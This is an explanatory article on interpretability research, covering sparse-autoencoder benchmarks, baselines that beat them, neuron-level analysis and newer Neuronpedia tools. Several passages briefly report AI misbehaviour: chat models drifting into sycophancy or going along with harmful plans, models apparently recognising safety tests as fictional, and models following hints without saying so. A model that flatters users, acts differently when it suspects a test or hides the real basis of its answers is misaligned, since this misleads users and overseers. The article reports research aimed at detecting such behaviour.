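| Loss recovered | Preserves the model's predictions when its reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Automated interpretability | Has latents whose activity a language model can predict from a label |
| Sparse probing | Has a single latent, or a few, that can identify a known concept such as positive sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Has latents for first letters that don't skip words |
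| Unlearning | Allows researchers to suppress dangerous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge |
| RAVEL | Allows them to make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as its language |
| Spurious correlation removal | Allows them to remove gender from a classifier that should judge only profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Allows them to switch off one concept without affecting classifiers for other concepts |

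The loss-recovered score compares the reconstruction with the worst case, in which zeros replace the activations. If the model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 10 with zeros and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the score is

$$\frac{10 - 2.4}{10 - 2} = 0.95$$

The loss has risen by a fifth, but the score still looks excellent. Replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros does so much damage that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well by comparison.

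The team trained more than 200 autoencoders on activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The autoencoders came in seven designs and three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, with 20 to 1,000 latents active per token. Three of the paper's five joint first authors, Lin, Tigges and Bloom, were at Decode Research at the time. Lin also built the Neuronpedia page where visitors can compare the results.

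With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma's activations best, and Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs. But Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests over most of the usual range of sparsity: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. A researcher who chose a design by its reconstruction score would have rejected the one that separated concepts best. Choosing a width by reconstruction score has a similar problem. Wider autoencoders reconstructed better and scored higher for interpretability, but most designs also showed more absorption as they got wider.

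The tests themselves have weaknesses. Sparse probing gave most autoencoders similar scores, and Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning tests. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka autoencoders lost their advantage at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because such a small model barely represents the concepts involved. Most of the results compare autoencoders only with one another. Single latents identified concepts better than single numbers from the residual stream, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks.

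### How absorption leaves gaps

Feature absorption can make a latent look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two directions, s and k, each of length one and at right angles. On the word "snake", its activations contain s + k. The autoencoder could activate an S latent and a snake latent, both at strength 1. It could also give the snake latent the combined direction (s + k)/√2, activate it at √2, and leave the S latent off. Both versions reconstruct the activations exactly, but their total activations differ:

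$$1 + 1 = 2 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

The word "snake" always starts with S, so a single latent can combine the direction for "snake" with the direction for starting with S without ever causing an error. The sparsity penalty favours this over using two latents. The S latent still activates on words such as "sun" and "sand" if they have no latents of their own.

Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and silent on an arbitrary 5%. A feature dashboard wouldn't reveal the gap, because every example on it would start with S. If "snake" were among the 5%, a researcher who relied on the latent would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the word's first letter. The gap is harmless for spelling, but a latent for dishonesty could likewise miss a common kind of lie if that kind had its own latent.

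The benchmark measures absorption by identifying the main latents for each letter, then finding words where these activate weakly or not at all and other latents supply the missing information. It also detects partial absorption, which Chanin and Bloom's original measure missed. Letting more latents activate on each token reduces absorption, but often makes individual latents harder to interpret.

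### Tests with known features

Most of these tests depend on concepts that people have labelled, but SynthSAEBench, the SAELens benchmark, uses artificial features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed it partly because they considered tests that rely on language models too noisy to tell similar autoencoder designs apart. Its activations are sums of feature directions, as sparse autoencoders assume, so they argue that a design that fails on this benchmark is unlikely to work on a real language model.

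Matching pursuit did badly on this benchmark because overlapping features add a little noise along many other directions, and the method uses that noise to improve its reconstruction without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more powerful encoders can easily overfit, which supports Bricken and colleagues' choice of a simple one.

Researchers can also use known features to check the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a set of 35 autoencoders for the same artificial model, in five designs and at seven levels of sparsity. The set also includes three deliberately broken autoencoders, with random weights or a shuffled decoder, and a perfect one whose latents are the first 4,096 true features. A benchmark that can't rank the perfect autoencoder clearly above the broken ones is little use for comparing real ones.

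### AxBench

The strongest criticism came from comparisons with methods that don't use autoencoders. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four locations in Gemma 2 models and treated each label as a concept. It used 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

In the detection task, each method had to identify which new texts contained the concept. Some texts were deliberately difficult, such as those that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

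In the steering task, the model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't score well by repeating a word like "baseball" if the answer ignores the instruction or is incoherent.

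These are the average scores across the four locations:

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
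| Autoencoder, latent chosen from the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference-in-means method is very simple. It averages the model's activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it, then uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. It beat the autoencoders on both tasks, but its lead in steering was small. It scored higher than they did on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, while prompting did so on about 94%. The autoencoders steered better than the linear probe, so the paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, isn't true of every simple baseline.

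For detection, most of the autoencoders' deficit came from the labels used to choose latents. When the researchers used the training examples to choose them instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with no change to the autoencoders. That is barely better than counting words, which scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels were part of the problem, since Neuronpedia's automated explanations tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. Better selection didn't improve steering, though, so a latent can be good at recognising a concept without being good at producing it.

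### Probes with and without autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to detect that a user is asking for something dangerous. If a few latents represent the relevant concept, a probe that uses only those latents might need fewer training examples than one that uses the raw activations, and it might be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns.

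The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For the main results, they used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. For comparison, the researchers applied five standard classification methods directly to the model's activations.

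Anyone who tries dozens of autoencoders will find one that wins on a given task by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation data to pick the best method for each task, then compared test results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Under normal conditions, an autoencoder probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average test performance.

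Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly mislabeled up to half of the training examples. Autoencoders brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, even though the user picked them for up to 40 tasks in some settings.

Autoencoder probes also did poorly when the test data differed from the training data, and ordinary logistic regression often did better. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in test sentences that were in a different language from the training sentences. Another replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. One probe for "living room" included a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score by 0.024, so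 irrelevant latents explain part of the problem.

People can read the labels of an autoencoder probe's latents. In the study, this at first seemed useful for finding mistakes and accidental patterns in the datasets, but simple methods applied to the model's ordinary activations gave similar results. The researchers don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. They tested two existing suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but not the Matryoshka designs that did well on SAEBench.

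### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a response to AxBench and the study of probes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who had helped make Gemma Scope, co-wrote the probe study, so the criticism came partly from people who had put a lot of work into the method.

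The team had also run its own experiment on detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Ordinary linear probes did better than autoencoder probes, including on kinds of message that weren't in the training data. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe is therefore better for catching harmful requests, and it takes far less compute because it doesn't require training an autoencoder first.

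The release of Gemma Scope 2 that December didn't reverse the decision, but the suite's extra training on conversations does address one weakness the experiment exposed.

### Better labels, better steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute much of the poor steering in AxBench to the latents' labels. They matched latents to topics that people had already assigned, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which it was active, then looked for the tag that best predicted high shares.

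Their matching score resembles the F1 score, a standard measure that combines false alarms and misses:

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of posts where the latent and the tag both mark the topic as present, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Ordinary F1 sets w to 1. With the settings the researchers chose, w is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. This favours latents that respond mainly to posts about a topic over those that respond to any passing mention. The researchers then dropped latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

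For labels from several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The researchers developed the method on layer 32, but it also worked on layer 17, which they hadn't used for tuning. For comparison, they steered with 100 random latents using their Neuronpedia labels and got roughly the same low scores as in AxBench. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better than their method, so the full title's claim that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines is true of only some baselines.

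The comparison also favours the new method in some ways. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the latents with the best matches, whereas Wu and colleagues tested a broad sample of concepts. Prompting also worked better with the simpler labels, so some of the improvement came from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier concepts can't explain all of it, because their latents nearly matched prompting at getting the concept into the answer, while latents with Neuronpedia's labels were much further behind. They also present choosing a separate steering strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues report doing the same.

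The result shows that some latents steer well and that Neuronpedia's default labels are a poor way to find them, but it doesn't show that autoencoders contain a good steering direction for every concept. Combining similar latents may improve steering further. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better results from groups than from single latents, as one would expect if autoencoders often split a concept between several latents.

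Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products, and call feature steering controlled damage to the model. They think it is mainly useful in research, where a successful intervention is good evidence that a label is right. The text that activates a latent could match its label because of a coincidence in the dataset, but if steering with the latent makes the model talk about baseball, the latent does influence what the model writes on that subject.

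### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer another defence of sparse autoencoders. They accept the negative results but argue that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified. AxBench and the probe study instead tested how well autoencoders could detect or produce concepts that researchers knew in advance.

They have straightforward explanations for the losses on known concepts. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which puts a probe that reads latents at a disadvantage. Prompting works well for steering because companies train their models to follow instructions. Someone with examples of a concept can use a linear probe, and someone who can describe it can write a prompt. But neither method produces a list of possible concepts for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

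One example is a study of which headlines attract the most clicks. Researchers train an autoencoder on representations of the headlines, label its latents, and see which ones predict the number of clicks, rather than guessing possible causes. These included latents for protests, economic inequality and how-to questions. A similar study of speeches in the US Congress looked for concepts that predict a speaker's party, and its latents included criticism of inaction and tax cuts for the wealthy. The other main example is Anthropic's research on how language models plan rhymes and add numbers, where nobody had listed the intermediate steps beforehand.

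These examples are encouraging but few. Movva, who co-led the position paper, also led the work on headlines and speeches. The Anthropic research used transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as a kind of sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested something close to discovery by looking for unknown faults in datasets, and simpler methods did about as well as autoencoders. The distinction helps explain why some tests fail, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are the best tool for the remaining tasks. Showing that would require comparisons like AxBench for discovery, which are harder to design because there is no list of correct answers.

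Peng and colleagues also note some recent successes with known concepts. They argue that the negative results needn't discourage exploration, and would like researchers to use autoencoders to find unknown biases in models and unexpected predictors of health outcomes.

### The case for neurons

By late 2026 some researchers were questioning whether learned dictionaries were necessary. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates how many separate jobs each neuron has in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The estimate treats each neuron as two halves, its positive and negative activations, because they can have different meanings. About 90% of the halves had one main job, often with related minor ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

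Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the definition of a job has also broadened. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" as training continued, and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of texts that activate this neuron would look random, but its history explains the connection. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization, and warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

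The image-model results challenge superposition more directly. Researchers first studied these problems in an older model, InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, without making it larger or adding data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated things in the same neuron, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

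Tigges and colleagues tested whether this also holds for a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, strong activations simulated token by token from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage caused by switching off the neuron.

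The sparsity result may depend partly on the choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left one always-active expert unchanged. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models, 17 of them dense. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, and the smallest needed 37.9%. Someone explaining one token in a large dense model would still have to consider a very large number of neurons.

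Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reaches a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron's automated description didn't mention John, much as Neuronpedia's older labels missed patterns that appear only in the next token.

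Researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This counters an old objection that neurons in different layers can't be compared. When the researchers traced how the model recalls facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so people could still follow the process.

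For practical use, the results for neurons look much like those for autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did better at steering, where they roughly matched trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models without an autoencoder, although this is the kind of discovery for which Peng and colleagues recommended autoencoders.

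Neurons may be able to replace dictionaries in circuit tracing too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora and Wu, who had also led AxBench, and their colleagues report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoders do. They built a complete tracing system on neurons. It works without training a dictionary and avoids reconstruction errors, because the model's own neurons reproduce its MLP outputs exactly.

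Other evidence favours autoencoders. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how distinctly neurons and latents respond to different concepts, using a statistical distance between their activations on each one. Jørgensen and Hansen cite this work as showing that latents are more monosemantic, meaning that each is more likely to respond to a single concept. This doesn't directly contradict Shone and Dunlap, because the "John" neuron would do badly on such a test for responding to both software and scripture, even though its effect on the output is consistent. Researchers may therefore prefer latents for studying which concepts a model detects in a text, and neurons for studying what its MLP layers do with that information.

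Neurons also exist only in the MLP blocks, so researchers can't use them to directly describe the output of an attention head or everything stored in the residual stream. They can do this with autoencoders trained at those locations.

Some researchers doubt that the new work makes models much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the AxBench researchers, regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people still understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Someone who knows what each of a million neurons does may still be unable to predict what the model will do, just as someone who knows what each part of an aircraft is for may be unable to predict how it will behave in a storm.

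Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its historical main goal of explaining whole models piece by piece. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted actions after they occur.

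## Methods on Neuronpedia other than sparse autoencoders

Until 2026, nearly everything on Neuronpedia came from an autoencoder or a transcoder, apart from the AxBench concepts and the directions that visitors uploaded. During 2026, the site added or featured seven kinds of tool that can work without either. Four came from Anthropic or its Fellows programme, one from OpenAI, and one from Sida Liu and Feijiang Han. The seventh was a large set of pages for neurons, which the site had started with.

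### The Assistant Axis

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but in some conversations it drifts towards another character and may start to flatter users or go along with harmful plans. Lu and colleagues, in the Anthropic Fellows programme, found a direction in activation space that tracks this drift. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) displays this direction as a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". Researchers can find such a direction without a sparse autoencoder, by comparing a model's average activations when it plays characters with those when it answers normally.

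The demonstration uses the axis to keep the model within its normal range. If d is the direction, with length one, and τ is the lower limit of the range, capping changes the activations x to

$$x' = x + \max(0,\ \tau - x \cdot d)\, d$$

Suppose τ is 2. If x · d has fallen to 0.5, capping adds 1.5 times d to x, which brings x · d back to 2. If x · d is 3, capping leaves x unchanged. Ordinary steering adds the same amount whether or not the model has drifted, so it is more likely to disturb answers that were fine.

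Visitors can compare ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a capped version in prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or start their own. Chanin and colleagues say the capped model is better at avoiding harmful, sycophantic and jailbroken answers but is "not unbreakable", and they invited visitors to try to break it. Three prepared conversations can't show how often capping fails. Capping also corrects little when a model gives bad advice in its usual assistant manner.

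### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns activations into a short list of latents, which somebody then has to label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns them straight into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues developed the method, which Anthropic released in May 2026 with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. It uses a pair of models. The activation verbalizer reads the activations at one token and writes a description. The activation reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations:

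$$x \;\to\; \text{description} \;\to\; \hat{x}$$

The closer x̂ is to x, the better the description scores, so training needs hardly any human labels.

The main weakness is confabulation: descriptions can contain invented details. The score applies to the whole description and doesn't check each statement. If the activations represent a sick cat and the verbalizer writes about a sick cat in a waiting room, x̂ may still be close to x, although nothing in the activations represents a waiting room. Readers can't easily tell which details are real. Lin and Chanin warned visitors about this at the launch and asked outside researchers for reliable benchmarks that are hard to game.

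The API initially offered two NLAs that Anthropic trained for the chat versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each user could make 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. At Joseph Bloom's request, Decode also let visitors edit the model's side of a conversation. For example, they can change its answer from "cat" to "dog" and read the description at the new word.

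Outside researchers have trained smaller NLAs. Andy Xu trained one for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly good on simple concepts but couldn't use it to reproduce harder results, such as a model planning ahead in a poem. Caleb DeLeeuw trained early versions for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer GPU with 4 gigabytes of memory.

NLAs may also help label the latents of sparse autoencoders. Lin and Chanin gave the verbalizer a latent's direction instead of ordinary activations, and sometimes got a reasonable label. This could cost less than using a leading commercial model, and it doesn't require anyone to choose examples or write instructions for the explainer. But they called the experiment very unscientific and said they had no idea why it worked.

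They also tried three ways to score existing labels. The first used the reconstructor to convert a label into activations, then compared these with the latent's direction. It almost always gave very low scores, perhaps because a latent's direction doesn't look much like a full set of activations. The second compared the label's meaning with that of the verbalizer's description, and worked better. The third used only the description's last paragraph and worked slightly better still, but only because Anthropic's NLAs happened to describe the token itself there. Francesco Zaffino later improved the labels by making a latent's direction look more like ordinary activations. He also used one model's NLA to label another model's latents.

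### The Jacobian lens

Neuronpedia finds the words a latent promotes by applying the output matrix $W_U$ to the latent's direction. Applying $W_U$ to all the activations at one location is called the logit lens. It works badly in early layers when later layers represent information differently.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens at Anthropic to correct for this. For each layer ℓ they calculate

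$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that describes how a tiny change in the first would change the second. The researchers average it over many pairs of tokens and 1,000 prompts, because a matrix from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt required. The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

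$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose the activations are (3, 1), the row of $W_U$ for "web" is (1, 0) and the row for "spider" is (0, 1). The logit lens puts "web" first, with 3 against 1. If later layers on average swap the two numbers, then $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (1, 3) and the Jacobian lens puts "spider" first. (The rescaling and the softmax don't change the order here.)

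In Neuronpedia's similar example, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens shows "spiders" as the top concept inside the model. Visitors can swap one concept for another. The software measures how much of the activations lies along each of the two words' directions, exchanges the amounts and leaves the rest unchanged. If replacing "spider" with "ant" made the model answer "six", that would be evidence that it had used the spider concept to reach its original answer. Neuronpedia found the swap easy to overdo in small models and had to apply it at fewer layers.

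The lens needs no autoencoder and can be made with few prompts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. Ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. Neuronpedia added support for ten more models within a week of the launch and by 10 July had lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B.

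Its main weakness is that each direction stands for a single token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. This matters less in a model with a richer vocabulary. The reviewer's team found that Qwen's lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" for ambiguous sentences, and suspects that English models have similar concepts that no single token can express. The results are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and mainly show the next word in the last few.

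Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" inside Claude during safety tests, even when it didn't write them. Suppressing these concepts sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. The reviewer found the readings persuasive but was less sure about the suppression experiments, because suppressing a concept also makes the model less likely to write the word, which alone could change what it does next.

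The reviewer considers the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders, with fewer settings to choose. Autoencoders probably capture more of the important concepts, but also more unimportant ones. The reviewer recommends the lens for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but thinks it is less useful for confirming them. A reader's test of Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen 2.5 7B supports this. The reader used the lens to look for cases where the model had followed a hint without saying so. It scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

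*J-Lens*, a replication on GPT-2, reports that the older logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. One test measured how well each lens recovered the model's next token, which isn't the Jacobian lens's main purpose, but the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words further ahead. The experimenter was a beginner, though the code passed two checks against known answers. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result is more a reason for caution with very small models than for distrusting the Jacobian lens on large ones. In October 2026, Neuronpedia announced a revised version, J++ Lens.

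### HeadVis

The attention heads in each layer copy information between tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an Anthropic tool for examining heads one at a time, and Neuronpedia used it to make pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Hovering over a word on one of these pages shows which earlier words the head attends to.

Visitors can also sort attention heads by what they do. Qwen 3.5 0.8B has 192 heads, 8 in each of its 24 layers. Lin and Chanin sorted these to find an induction head, which helps a model repeat earlier text. When a token appears a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time. In their example, the head attends to earlier mentions of a beetle's Latin name while the model writes the name again.

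HeadVis doesn't need a sparse dictionary for these displays, but Luger and colleagues often used one to work out why a head attended to a particular word. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". They found that an earlier head had stored information about Zambia at the "a". The later head seemed to be connecting two places that didn't belong together, an explanation they couldn't have found from the attention pattern alone. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

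The main weakness is that attention patterns become hard to read beyond the early layers. One head can also do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues describe an early head that connects the two tokens in years such as 1776, joins pieces of long words and links line breaks. The public code also lacks some features that Anthropic uses, including the option to enter new text and see how a head responds.

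### Weight-sparse transformers, ICA and neurons

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer avoids the need for a dictionary by changing the model itself. Gao and colleagues kept most of the weights at zero while training a model on Python code, so each neuron connects to only a few other parts and people can follow the connections directly. The weakness is that ordinary models aren't built this way. Lin and colleagues also warn that the work isn't fully validated and that researchers should use it cautiously.

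Decode had to adapt Neuronpedia's pages for this model. Positive and negative activations both carry meaning, so the new pages show them separately. One neuron, for example, activates most positively on the Python keyword `for` and most negatively on the function `sorted`. The usual explainers gave broad labels such as "snippets of code", so Decode wrote an explainer for Python that produces labels such as "for loop and its iterable". Decode also had to simplify the example code, because the original contained comments and variable names with words the model had never seen in training.

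Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard statistical method for separating mixed signals. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, apply it to the activations of ordinary models. A direction that mixes many unrelated things tends to have values in a bell curve, while one that responds to a particular topic is near zero most of the time and occasionally very large. Excess kurtosis measures this difference:

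$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Here z is the value along a direction, μ its average and σ its standard deviation. A bell curve scores 0, and a direction whose value is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest scores about 95. ICA rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, then looks for the directions whose values are furthest from a bell curve.

ICA doesn't need a trained dictionary, but it can find at most one direction for each number in the activations. For GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the limit is 768, compared with the 24,576 latents in each of Bloom's autoencoders. Liu and Han report that the ICA directions are competitive with public autoencoders on SAEBench's sparse-probing test. ICA also works well for interventions that change only a few directions, but changing 500 at once disrupts the model more broadly because 500 is a large share of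 the total. They recommend ICA for small and medium interventions and don't consider it a replacement for large autoencoders.

In a sentence about a bank, an autoencoder's latents usually activate most strongly on one word or a short phrase, while the activations of ICA's directions rise and fall across "bank", "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash". Some ICA directions nearly match an autoencoder latent, but many have no close match.

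In November 2026, a Neuronpedia blog post featured ICA Lens and the site's new neuron pages. The pages cover 8.6 million neurons from nine models according to the blog, or ten according to the site's documentation. They do not require an autoencoder. Their main weakness is that they cover only the MLP blocks.

The 1.3 million community explanations would also cover only about 15% of the neurons, even if each described a different one. Researchers presumably generated most of these explanations with language models, since there are far too many to write by hand.

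### interp-engine

Almost all these methods read activations from a running model, and some also change them. In January 2026, Neuronpedia was using nnsight to do this for several of its models. In August it released interp-engine, which now runs all the site's production work, including the Jacobian lens, NLAs, circuit tracing and steering.

Interp-engine is built on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly for many users at once. Lin says standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. Interp-engine has 34 named points where researchers can read or change a model's internal values. The names are the same for every supported model, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on GPT-2 and Gemma 4 without rewriting the code for each. Decode checked interp-engine's output on more than 50 models against other tools, and found mistakes in some of them. An online guide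 helps users choose the smallest GPU that can run a given model.

Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on the large model DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a separate demonstration on the same model, interp-engine finished a Jacobian-lens run about seven times as fast, with the same output.

Transformers is an easy baseline to beat on speed. *vLLM-Lens*, a similar tool in a UK government code repository, was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers in its developers' tests and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. Those tests used a different model and task, so they can't establish whether vLLM-Lens is faster than interp-engine, but they suggest that much of interp-engine's advantage comes from vLLM. A comparison with nnsight would better measure how much Neuronpedia gained from the change. The site can now host larger models, accept longer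 texts and raise its request limits.

Sparse autoencoders need this kind of software too. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes modifying SGLang, a competitor to vLLM, to train an autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The system collected activations for 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could cover 3 billion tokens in about six hours, while a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

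### Headlines and autoencoders

Neuronpedia published 13 blog posts between March 2025 and November 2026. The table sorts them by the first method in the headline, or in the subtitle where the headline names none:

| Main subject | Posts | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 2 | April and November 2025 |
| Circuit tracing | 3 | June and August 2025, April 2026 |
| Other methods | 6 | January, May, June, July, October and November 2026 |
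| The platform | 2 | March 2025, August 2026 |

None of the eight posts in 2026 leads with sparse autoencoders. If circuit tracing counts as part of the same family because it uses transcoders, then four of the five posts in 2025 lead with a method from that family, but only one of the 2026 posts does.

However, Decode kept adding autoencoders. The January post led with the Assistant Axis but also announced Gemma Scope 2. The May and June posts led with NLAs and HeadVis but also announced 14 more autoencoders: five for Qwen 3.5, four for Qwen 3, three for Gemma 4 and two for Olmo 3. Modal, a cloud-computing company, donated the computing for two of the Qwen 3.5 autoencoders.

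The full list of releases changed less than the headlines. In October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 35 releases: 24 were sparse autoencoders, close variants or tests of them, four were transcoders or circuit-tracing tools, and only seven were something else. But the list favours older methods, because releases stay on it whether or not anyone still uses them.

Public usage figures don't show which methods researchers prefer. Ecosyste.ms counted 98 forks of Neuronpedia's GitHub repository in April 2026, but each fork copies the code for the whole site. SAELens's weekly downloads show that people still install an autoencoder library, but not how many use Neuronpedia's newer tools instead. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the site's Jacobian lenses. When Lin and Chanin polled users in June, they asked which models people wanted, not which methods. The headlines therefore show where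 new ideas came from in 2026, but they are poor evidence that researchers stopped using autoencoders.

### How exposed are the library and the website?

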